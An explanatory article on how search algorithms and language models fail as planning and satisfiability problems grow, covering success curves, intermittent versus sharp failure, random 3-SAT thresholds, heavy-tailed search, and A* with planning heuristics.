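# How search algorithms and language models fail as problems grow: sharp cut-offs and zones of intermittent failure

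## What a success curve shows and what it hides

A solver is a computer program that takes the description of a problem and returns a solution, such as a timetable without clashes or a list of moves for a robot arm. Solvers generally do well on small problems and fail on big ones. Some have a *hard wall*, a size below which they solve almost every problem and above which they solve almost none. Others have a *zone of intermittent failure*, a range of sizes in which they solve some problems and fail on others of about the same size. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that classical planning programs run into hard walls on a block-stacking puzzle, while the language model Gemini 3 Pro goes through what the paper calls a "zone of instability".

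Someone who knows where a solver's sharp cut-off lies can keep every problem below it. When failures are intermittent, there is no such cut-off, and a run of early successes is weak evidence about the next attempt. Telling the two patterns apart takes some care because the usual way of measuring success discards part of the information.

### Search algorithms and reasoning models

A search algorithm works with states, which are complete descriptions of a situation at one moment. It lists every state that a single allowed action can reach from the starting state, then does the same for those states, and continues until it finds one that meets the goal. Practical algorithms use a rule of thumb, called a heuristic, to choose which state to examine next. They stop when they find a solution or run out of *budget*, the time or memory that the tester allows. Search is hard because the number of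 states grows so quickly. Three labelled blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Most of these programs give the same outcome when run twice on the same problem, except occasionally when a run finishes within seconds of the deadline.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The model has no stored list of states unless it writes one out, and its budget is measured mainly in tokens.

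### A planning task with three blocks

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The stock example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time between stacks on a table. The rules fit in a few lines. A contest file from 2000 that Chalmers University of Technology hosts defines four actions:

| Action | What must hold before | What holds after |
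|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the hand is empty |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, nothing is on y |

Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County include a problem with three blocks. At the start, A is on the table, B is on A and C is on B. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A plan with six actions reaches the goal: unstack C from B, put C down, unstack B from A, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

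Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised for a planning competition in 1998. The original manual, *PDDL*, describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can be true and what actions do. A PDDL task comes in two files (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). The domain file holds the general rules, such as the four actions above. The task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A *classical planner* reads both files and searches for a plan, while a language model can read them as text and write a plan directly.

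A *validator* then checks the result. The standard one, VAL, accepts a plan only if every action is possible when it comes up and the final state meets every part of the goal. A plan for the three blocks that began by unstacking B would fail at once, since C is still on top of it. A plan that stopped after four actions would also fail, because B would be on C but A would still be on the table. VAL gives no partial credit, so a thousand-step plan with one such error is scored as a complete failure. VAL is itself a large and heavily optimised program. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) worried that the optimisations make it hard to see whether the code matches the meaning of PDDL, so they built a validator with formally verified code.

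A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models are neither. A validator makes up for the lack of soundness by letting the tester discard every invalid plan, but it can't supply a valid plan that the model failed to write. Completeness guarantees a plan only if the planner has unlimited time and memory, and Corrêa and colleagues gave theirs 30 minutes and 8 GiB per task. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a test of planning programs written by language models, found that soundness mattered for performance and that completeness was not always necessary.

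How far a planner gets before its budget runs out also depends on whether it must find a shortest plan (*optimal* planning) or just any valid plan (*satisficing* planning). In the example above, a planner could set B down on the table before stacking it on C. That plan takes eight actions instead of six, so it is acceptable in satisficing planning but counts as a failure in optimal planning. An optimal planner must also rule out every shorter plan before it stops, which can use up the budget on problems that a satisficing planner handles easily. LAMA, a common baseline, is satisficing, while A* search with the LM-Cut heuristic is optimal. Comparisons between the two kinds of planner need to account for this difference.

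### The shape of the curve

To draw a *success curve*, a tester gives a solver problems of increasing size and plots the share it solves. Two numbers summarise most of the picture. The *50% size* is the size at which the curve crosses one half. The *transition width* is the range of sizes over which success falls from high to low, here from 84% to 16%. (In a bell-shaped distribution these percentages lie one standard deviation either side of the middle.)

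With a hard wall the curve is a step, and its transition width is close to zero.

By contrast, success declines at a steady exponential rate when a task takes *n* steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the solver gets each step right with the same probability *p*, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, success drops to 84% after 17 steps, to 50% after 69 and to 16% after 182. The transition width is 165 steps, about 2.4 times the 50% size. That ratio is the same for every value of *p*, because a more reliable solver only stretches the curve sideways. The decline begins with the first step, so even small tasks carry some risk of failure.

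An S-curve stays near the top for a while, falls, and flattens out near zero. The fall can be wide or narrow, and a very narrow one is practically a step. A "hard wall" is therefore a matter of degree, and a reasonable measure is the width of the fall divided by the problem size at which the success rate is 50%.

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to list moves that would bring an agent to a red ball on a grid with obstacles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the problems that needed at most ten moves, 85% of those with 11 to 15, 59% with 16 to 20, 45% with 21 to 30 and 13% beyond that. Malek and colleagues used straight-line interpolation to put its 50% size at about 23 moves. The same method puts the 84% point near 13 moves and the 16% point near 36, so the transition width is also about 23 moves. That is far too wide for a wall but narrower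 than an exponential decline, which with the same 50% size would already have a failure rate of about a fifth on seven-move problems. The data come in five coarse bands, the last one open-ended, so these estimates aren't very precise, but an S-curve seems the best description.

### Two ways to score one half

An S-curve can arise even if nothing about the solver is random. If each problem has its own exact breaking point, and those points are spread over a range of sizes, the average success rate over many problems will fall gradually. A middling score at one size may therefore mean that the solver is unreliable on each problem, or that it always solves some problems and always fails on others.

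Take ten problems of the same size and run two imaginary solvers on each of them four times. Solver A has an even chance on every problem. Solver B always solves five of them and never solves the other five. A tick marks a success:

| Problem | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | A, run 3 | A, run 4 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | B, run 3 | B, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
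| 2 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| 7 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| 9 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 10 | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Solved | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The columns for run 1 are identical. A tester who stopped there would have no way to tell the solvers apart, however carefully they studied the results. (The table is tidier than life. With real coin tosses, about one problem in eight would come out the same way four times running.)

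A short formula shows why more problems would not help. Write ρ for the solver's chance of success on a given problem and μ for the average of ρ over all problems. The variance of a single result, a standard measure of spread, then splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = average of ρ(1 − ρ) + variance of ρ

The first term on the right is variation between runs of one problem, and the second is variation between problems. For Solver A the sum is 0.25 + 0, and for Solver B it is 0 + 0.25. One run per problem can estimate only the total on the left, which depends only on the average score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) builds its analysis of AI agents on this split. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first part prediction noise and the second data noise, and gives the example of a model that always gives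 the same answers and gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. On a fresh set of 100 questions, its score will typically shift by about five, as it would if the model guessed by tossing a coin. An ordinary error bar doesn't separate the two kinds of noise.

This difference matters a great deal in practice. The probability that *k* separate attempts at the same problem all succeed is called *pass^k*. For four attempts, it averages 6% for Solver A and 50% for Solver B. The ranking reverses if retries are allowed and a validator can pick out a correct answer. Four attempts then give A a 94% chance on any problem, while B stays at 50%. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, pass^k cannot be calculated by raising the average score to the power *k*, since that would give 6% for both solvers. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, adds that a measured pass^k predicts the results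 of new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same.

Actual language models fall between Solver A and Solver B. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications for 581 programming problems three times and got about 57% right each time. It solved 35% of the problems on all three runs and 76% at least once. Those figures would be 18% and 92% for a model like Solver A, and both would be 57% for a model like Solver B. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between problems. This share would be 0 for Solver A and 1 for Solver B, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants.

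Models with similar averages can differ a good deal in how consistently they solve the same problem. Malek and colleagues ran each of their 320 grid problems three times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77% and Kimi-K2.5 averaged 75%, but Opus had mixed results on 19% of the problems and Kimi on 43%. Kimi failed all three times on only 5%, against 14% for Opus. A little of Kimi's inconsistency is an artefact, because 28 of its answers on the largest grids never came back and were counted as failures. Even if each of those was the only failure on its problem, about 35% of Kimi's problems would still be mixed without them. Three runs are also too few to reveal all inconsistency, since a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem will pass all three times in 73% of cases.

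Model rankings can change with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but only 18% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average score but second on pass^20, with 47%.

By definition, a zone of intermittent failure can arise because problems of equal size differ in difficulty or because a solver's results vary on the same problem. Only the first explanation is possible for a classical planner that behaves the same way every time, but either or both could apply to a language model. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model a single attempt per task, and Bohnet and colleagues list one outcome per problem. That is enough data to draw a success curve, but not to tell how often a model that failed a problem would fail it again on a second try.

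### What counts as size

The tester also has to choose a measure of problem size for the horizontal axis. The number of objects is the easiest, because anyone can count blocks without solving the puzzle. But two problems with the same number of blocks may need plans of very different lengths, since some blocks never have to move. Plan length tracks the amount of work more closely, although the tester has to know a good plan beforehand. For tasks that have no objects in common, such as repairing software and booking travel, researchers often use the time a skilled person would need, though this estimate depends on whom they timed.

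Changing the measure of problem size can change the shape of a success curve even though the results stay the same. If plan length grows much faster than the number of objects, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a decline that is gradual when plotted against steps will look abrupt when plotted against objects. A logarithmic scale, often used for the time a task takes a person, squeezes large tasks together and makes a long decline look steeper. Transition widths measured in blocks and in minutes therefore can't be compared.

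When a measure of problem size tracks difficulty badly, results also vary more among problems of the same size. In tests by Malek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest grids to 61% on the largest. When the same attempts are grouped by plan length instead, the rate falls from nearly 100% to 22%. On the largest grids, the model solved 88% of the third of problems with the shortest plans and 25% of the third with the longest, so a good part of its mixed record on those grids came from grouping problems with short and long plans together.

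## Random satisfiability problems: a true threshold, and language models tested on it

A satisfiability problem is a list of conditions, and the task is to meet them all at once or show that this is impossible. Researchers can generate such problems at random and at any size. They have known since the early 1990s that these problems switch abruptly from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at a particular density of conditions, and that the switch gets sharper as the problems grow. An exponential decline in success, by contrast, keeps the same relative width. Random satisfiability is therefore a standard for judging recent claims that language models go through a "phase transition".

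### A formula with three variables

In 3-SAT, the most studied version, every variable is either true or false. Each condition, or *clause*, names three variables with a wanted value for each, and one match is enough for the clause to hold. This formula has three variables and four clauses:

(a or b or c) and (a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or not c)

The first clause is false only if a, b and c are all false. Each of the other clauses also rules out one of the eight possible assignments. The four assignments that satisfy the whole formula are those in which a and c differ. Three variables allow eight different clauses, and a formula containing all eight would rule out every assignment.

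The ratio of clauses to variables, usually written α, is 4/3 here. To make a random formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Every clause rules out an eighth of the 2ⁿ assignments, so the average number of survivors is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

This average drops below one when α passes 5.19, and for large *n* almost no formula beyond that point has a solution. The actual threshold is lower, at about 4.267, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and α = 4.267, the average is about 230,000 solutions per formula, yet a large share of formulas have none.

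### Two sharp changes near the same ratio

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, studied several search problems, including graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. They found that the hard cases cluster around a critical value of some parameter. In graph colouring, the chance that a solution exists falls from near one to near zero at that value. They took the term "phase transition" from physics, where it describes changes such as the freezing of water.

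Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, generated random 3-SAT formulas with 20, 40 and 50 variables at many ratios of clauses to variables. They counted the steps the Davis–Putnam procedure took to decide whether each one had a solution. This procedure gives one variable a value, simplifies the formula and fills in any values the remaining clauses now force. If a clause can no longer be satisfied, the procedure returns to its last free choice and tries the other value. The step count peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which half the formulas had a solution. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, show the same peak in the running time of MiniSAT, a later solver.

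An intuitive explanation for the peak is that, near the threshold, the solver may discover a bad choice only after making many more, and then has to undo them all. With few clauses, most choices leave some solution open, so the solver seldom has to go back. With many clauses, contradictions turn up early and rule out large parts of the search at once.

The drop in the share of satisfiable formulas depends only on the formulas, while the peak in running time also depends on the solver. Some problems have the drop but are not hard to solve. For example, 2-SAT, which has two variables per clause, has a threshold at α = 1, but fast algorithms solve it at every ratio.

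Neither change by itself creates a sharp cut-off in a solver's success. A complete solver with enough time gives the right answer below, at and above the threshold, so its success rate stays at 100% even as the share of satisfiable formulas drops sharply. A cut-off appears only when a tester sets a time limit and increases *n*, because search time near the threshold grows exponentially.

Kirkpatrick and Selman (1994), in *Critical Behavior in the Satisfiability of Random Boolean Expressions*, measured how quickly the drop sharpens. They plotted the share of unsatisfiable formulas against α for formulas with up to 100 variables. The curves got steeper as the number of variables, *n*, grew, and multiplying the distance from the threshold by *n* to the power 2/3 made them coincide. With that scaling, the transition width shrinks by a factor of 4.6 for each tenfold increase in *n*.

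That rate can't continue forever, because Wilson (2002) proved that for very large formulas the width shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*, or a factor of about 3.2 per tenfold increase in *n*. But Friedgut (1999) had already proved that the transition becomes perfectly sharp in the limit, which justifies calling it a threshold. The same scaling implies that the drop is still very gradual at ten variables, the largest size on which Hazra and colleagues tested language models.

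### One problem, very different running times

Search can also fail intermittently. A solver's rules leave many choices open, such as which of two equally promising variables to try first. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman, Crato and Kautz (2000) broke such ties at random and ran the solver many times on the same problem. One of their test problems was to complete a partly filled grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Some runs finished within seconds, while others would have gone on effectively forever.

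The distribution of running times had a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a very long run falls off slowly, roughly as a power of the time. Suppose the chance of a run lasting longer than *t* seconds is 1/√*t* for any *t* above one. Half the runs finish within 4 seconds, but one in ten is still going after 100 seconds, and about one in 300 after a day. The average running time is infinite, so the mean of a sample keeps jumping upwards as the tester adds runs.

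Runs are long when an early choice rules out every solution. The solver then has to search everything that follows from that choice before it can revise it, and this search grows exponentially with the number of variables still unassigned. Another run may happen to choose well at the start and finish almost at once.

The remedy is to stop early and start again with new random choices. In the example, a solver that restarts every 4 seconds has a 50% chance of success on each attempt. In 100 seconds it gets 25 attempts, and the chance that all fail is about one in 33 million, compared with one in ten for a single uninterrupted run. Modern solvers restart routinely, and many lengthen the time between restarts so that a problem that needs a long run eventually gets one.

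A randomised solver with a fixed budget can therefore behave like a reasoning model that solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next. The solver fails by running out of time instead of returning a wrong answer, though, so the user knows when to retry. Restarts are also limited, because showing that a formula has no solution requires ruling out every possibility, and no lucky first choice removes that work. Gomes, Fernández, Selman and Bessière (2005) found that heavy tails fade as problems become harder and nearly every run gets long. Intermittent failure in search is thus distinct from the satisfiability threshold, and often occurs on problems that most runs solve easily.

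### Language models on random 3-SAT

Hazra and colleagues gave about 5,000 random formulas to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The formulas had three to ten variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. In one version, the models received the clauses as lists of numbers. In the other, each clause was a diner, and the model had to choose a single menu that, for each diner, included something they liked or left out something they disliked. The model could also answer that no menu would suit everyone.

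The four models other than DeepSeek R1 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region around the threshold. Worked examples in the prompt did not help there. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, had found about the same figure for GPT-4 Turbo in a test on roughly 6,000 formulas. The accuracy of the weaker models in that test, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, did not recover at high ratios.

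The newer models are least accurate around the values of α where a solver takes longest. This doesn't show that they struggle for the same reason as a search program, because guessing could produce much of the same pattern. With ten variables and ten clauses, a random assignment satisfies the whole formula 26% of the time. With 43 clauses, near the threshold, it does so about 0.3% of the time. Far above the threshold, almost no formula has a solution, so a model that answers "impossible" whenever the list of clauses is long will nearly always be right, but neither shortcut works at values of α in between.

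Hazra and colleagues present evidence for this. The accuracy of the same four models rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, in both the easy and hard regions. They also suspect that models treat a long input as a sign that no solution exists. In one transcript, the model wrote that solving the formula by hand was infeasible, then returned the empty answer, which means "no solution". At a high ratio, that answer would usually be marked correct. Accuracy also dipped at the threshold of 2-SAT, where search is easy but guessing is hard. The dip therefore seems to follow the scarcity of solutions and the uncertainty about whether one exists, more than the difficulty of search.

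DeepSeek R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy regions, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many assignments satisfied the formula. On 2-SAT it was nearly perfect, with no dip. Its written reasoning contained recognisable pieces of a search algorithm: it tried values, worked out what they forced, and went back to earlier choices when it met contradictions. R1 was made by training DeepSeek V3 further, so a different base model can't explain the gap between the two. The comparison isn't entirely even, however, because R1 could use up to 32,000 tokens for its reasoning, while V3's output was limited to 8,000.

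R1 still made errors that a correct search program would not make. It sometimes stopped before exploring every branch and declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It overlooked clauses, in one case considering only 47 of 48, and after backtracking, it sometimes treated a variable it had just released as still fixed. MiniSAT's running time falls again at high ratios, but R1's reasoning stayed long because it tried several strategies before concluding that no solution existed.

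Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, which a simple program can check almost instantly, so the hard region in these tests is hard only relative to other tiny formulas. Hazra and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menu puzzles into formulas and pass them to MiniSAT. Accuracy then reached nearly 100% at every ratio, so the model had understood the puzzles it failed to solve.

The experiment also does not show how success changes with size, since the horizontal axis is α and each point pools formulas with different numbers of variables. The pool has about 200 combinations of size and ratio, which leaves some 25 tested formulas for each. A score near one half from 25 formulas has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether accuracy drops more steeply with, say, ten variables than with five. Without repeated runs of the same formula, the experiment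 also cannot show whether R1's errors fell on particular formulas or varied from one attempt to the next.

A later test suggests that the best reasoning models now do much better than these results. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025 on satisfiability, one of nine kinds of puzzle in the study. All six models solved the two easiest levels, and most failed from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels. The difficulty setting combines the numbers of variables and clauses, so a failure at level three could come from a larger formula, a ratio closer to the threshold, or both.

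### Is there a phase transition in language models?

To test for a threshold like the one in 3-SAT, an experimenter can hold size fixed, vary a second measure of difficulty, and then repeat this at larger sizes. If there is a threshold, the curves should get steeper and settle around the same point. A single steep curve is much weaker evidence, because its steepness depends on the axis scale and on which points the experimenter measured.

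Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, make the most explicit claim. They gave 16 models sets of premises and asked whether a statement was true, false or uncertain, so that guessing yields one third. Their difficulty score adds up the logical operators in a problem, with weights from 1 for "and" to 3.5 for "either but not both", adds 2 for each step of reasoning, and takes the square root of the total. They report that accuracy stays stable over some ranges of this score and then collapses abruptly. Their full results by difficulty band look more gradual, as these four models illustrate (accuracy in per cent):

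| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 54 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |

Qwen3-14B has the steepest fall between neighbouring bands of all 16 models, at 25 percentage points. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the fall from 84% to 16% takes about four of the nine bands for Qwen2.5-7B, nearly five for Qwen3-14B and more than six for GPT-4.1 Mini, so these transitions are wide. DeepSeek V3.1 never falls to 16%.

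Zhang and colleagues chose the weights in the difficulty score, which forms the axis, by searching for values that made the score correlate with accuracy on a separate set of problems. They chose the square root in a similar way, although it improved the correlation only from −0.391 to −0.399. A square root squeezes high scores together, which makes any decline among the hardest problems look steeper. The score can still be useful as a measure of difficulty, but the location and steepness of a drop can't be interpreted independently of the tuning.

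One of their checks comes close to holding size fixed. As the score rose, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%, 93% and 85% among problems with one to five premises, and from 78% to 67%, 62% and 50% among those with roughly 14 to 18. Both declines are fairly steady. The second is steeper, as expected if the threshold sharpens with size, but it covers a higher range of scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of difficulty. The number of supposed transitions also varies erratically within the Gemma 3 family. Zhang and colleagues count two for the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions, and one for the smallest and largest. I would expect the number to be more stable if the transitions were a property of the problems themselves.

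The nine puzzles in the study by Utsho and colleagues are satisfiability, letter arithmetic, graph colouring, river crossing, Tower of Hanoi, water jugs, checker jumping, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Each has five or six levels of difficulty, and programs check every answer. Averaged over models and puzzles, the pass rate falls most between levels three and four. Utsho and colleagues describe the pattern as "phase-transition-like".

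Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, but almost any declining curve has such a point, even a gradual S-curve. They also chose the difficulty levels, which are unevenly spaced, and their description of level five as "beyond typical LRM capacity" (LRM stands for large reasoning model) already assumes the outcome. If they had added two more levels between the third and the fourth, the same models might have shown a gentle slope. They concede that finer levels could reveal gradual decline.

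Its individual results don't follow one pattern either. Nearly every model failed Sudoku at every level, so there is no drop to locate. On Rubik's Cube, all six models passed the first three levels, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. Utsho and colleagues used the category "collapse" for answers that were incomplete or unreadable within the token budget, which they did not raise for harder puzzles. Some of these failures may therefore be more like a search program running out of time than a breakdown in reasoning.

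Utsho and colleagues also propose that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, while pattern matching would collapse. I don't think this inference works. An exact search algorithm is genuinely algorithmic, yet it stops abruptly when its budget runs out. A small, constant error rate per step can also look like a collapse in Tower of Hanoi when results are plotted against the number of disks.

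Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested 101 models on 44 kinds of freshly generated problem, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku and N-Queens, the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They report that performance drops sharply from tasks of polynomial complexity, where the computation needed grows modestly with size, to tasks of exponential complexity, where it grows far faster. On the hardest group of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% and Llama 3.3 70B 27%. But this drop is between different tasks, such as addition and Sudoku, so it doesn't show a threshold within any one of them.

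Even the shapes of individual curves are hard to compare, because the size ranges differ. Arithmetic lists have 8 to 64 numbers, while N-Queens boards have 4 to 12 squares a side. Sudoku puzzles have 30 to 50 empty cells, and varying that number is closer to varying α than *n* because it changes how much of the grid is missing. If an extra empty cell adds more work than an extra number, models with the same per-step reliability could decline gently over list lengths and steeply over empty cells. The satisfiability problems have at most eight variables and 20 clauses, so those with eight variables have a ratio of at most 2.5, well below the 3-SAT threshold.

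*BeyondBench* also adjusts problem size to the model. If a problem would need more than 85% of a model's token limit, the generator repeatedly cuts its size by a fifth until it fits. Srivastava and colleagues do this so that a model doesn't lose marks for an answer it had no room to write, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare reasoning ability. But the adjustment also removes the largest problems, where a fixed token limit would be most likely to produce a sharp cut-off.

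## Heuristic search: exponential cost against a fixed budget

Fixed limits affect classical planners even more, because a planner's work tends to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Most classical planners use heuristic search. The standard version is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968.

### How A* works

For every state it reaches, A* records *g*, the number of actions on the shortest route found so far from the start. It also uses a heuristic to compute *h*, an estimate of how many more actions it will take to reach the goal. The sum *f* = *g* + *h* estimates the length of a whole plan that passes through the state.

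The program keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet examined, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the state with the lowest *f* off the list.
2. If it meets the goal, stop and trace the route back to the start.
3. Otherwise *expand* it: generate every state that one action can reach from it, compute their *f* values, and add them to the list unless an equally short route to them is already known.

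A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining distance. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a shortest plan. When A* takes a goal state off the list, that state's *f* is the actual length of its plan, and every unfinished alternative has an *f* at least as high.

Take the earlier three-block problem, where C is on B and B is on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A simple heuristic counts the goal conditions that don't yet hold. One action can make at most one of them true, so the count is admissible. A* then examines these states:

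| State | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on B, B on A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| hand holds C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C on the table | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| hand holds B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B on C | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| hand holds A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A on B, B on C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The hand could also have put B on the table, which gives a state with *g* = 4, *h* = 2 and *f* = 6. That state is still on the list when the program takes the goal off the list, but any plan through that state needs at least six actions, so A* can ignore it. The program has expanded six of the 22 possible states.

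To guarantee that its plan is the shortest, A* must expand every state whose *f* is below that plan's length. If it skipped one, it could not rule out a shorter plan through that state. Lower estimates therefore make A* expand more states, and if *h* is zero everywhere, it searches outwards from the start.

### Better estimates, and planners that don't need a shortest plan

Many planning heuristics solve a simplified task, called the "delete relaxation", in which actions never make anything false. For example, the hand still counts as empty after it picks up a block. The shortest plan for the relaxed three-block problem has five actions, because the hand never has to put C down. That is much closer to the true length of six than the count of two. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, so planners approximate it.

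*Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions* (Helmert and Domshlak, 2009) introduced one such approximation, the LM-Cut heuristic. It looks for a *landmark*, which here means a set of actions such that every plan must contain at least one of them. It adds the cost of the cheapest action in the set to its estimate, subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the set, and looks for another landmark. The subtraction prevents any cost from being counted twice, so the estimate stays admissible.

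LAMA gives up the guarantee of a shortest plan to find some plan quickly. It starts with greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest *h* and ignores *g* (Richter and Westphal, 2010, *The LAMA Planner*). It uses two heuristics, each with its own list of states. One estimates the length of a relaxed plan. The other counts the landmarks still to be achieved, where a landmark in LAMA is a fact that must hold at some point in every plan, such as the hand holding A. LAMA also keeps extra lists for states reached by actions that a heuristic marks as helpful. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it gives these extra lists priority for the next 1,000 states.

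Once it has a plan, LAMA restarts from the initial state with weighted A*, which ranks states by *w* × *h* + *g*. It lowers the weight *w* in later rounds and keeps looking for better plans until time runs out. Bonet and Geffner (2001) note in *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0* that weighted A* with an admissible heuristic finds a plan at most *w* times as long as the shortest. LAMA's heuristics can overestimate, so this bound doesn't apply to its plans. Whether LAMA finds a plan within the limit depends only on the greedy search, because the later rounds start after a plan has been found.

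### Exponential work with an almost perfect heuristic

Helmert and Röger (2008) showed in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* that A* is still slow in several simple planning domains even if its heuristic is never wrong by more than a small constant. They assumed an estimate equal to the true remaining distance minus a constant *c* (or zero, if that would be negative) and counted the states that A* must still expand.

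Their clearest example is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. The shortest plan is obvious: take two balls at a time. With *n* balls, the number of possible states is

2 × (2ⁿ + 2*n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n*(*n* − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻²)

The three terms in brackets cover a robot that carries no balls, one ball or two balls. The factor of 2 in front accounts for the two rooms the robot can be in. For four balls this gives 2 × (16 + 64 + 48) = 256 states.

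If *n* is even and a carried ball counts as being in the robot's room, every state with an even number of balls in each room, except two, lies on some shortest plan. The robot can take the balls in any order, and each order passes through different states. With a perfect heuristic, all these states have an *f* equal to the length of the shortest plan, so A* can follow one route and ignore the rest. If the estimates are too low by one, the states' *f* values all fall below that length, and A* has to expand nearly all of these states before it can stop.

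| Balls | Shortest plan | Possible states | Expanded if h is 1 too low | Expanded if h is 3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

With a heuristic error of one, the search must thus expand about half of all states, and with an error of three, nearly all. Each additional ball adds three actions to the plan and more than doubles the work.

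A lift problem called Miconic behaves in much the same way. In one family of tasks, *n* passengers wait on different floors and all want to go to the ground floor. With ten passengers there are 649,539 states, and A* still expands more than 98% of them when its heuristic is too low by four.

For Blocksworld, Helmert and Röger considered a single tower whose top block must move to the bottom while the others keep their order. The blocks in between must all come off and go back on. They can stand in any number of temporary stacks, and every way of dividing them among stacks is part of some shortest plan. With a heuristic error of one, A* must expand at least 914 states for 8 blocks, 17,045 for 10, 453,698 for 12 and 103,071,652 for 15. Over this range, each extra block multiplies the count by between 4 and 6.5.

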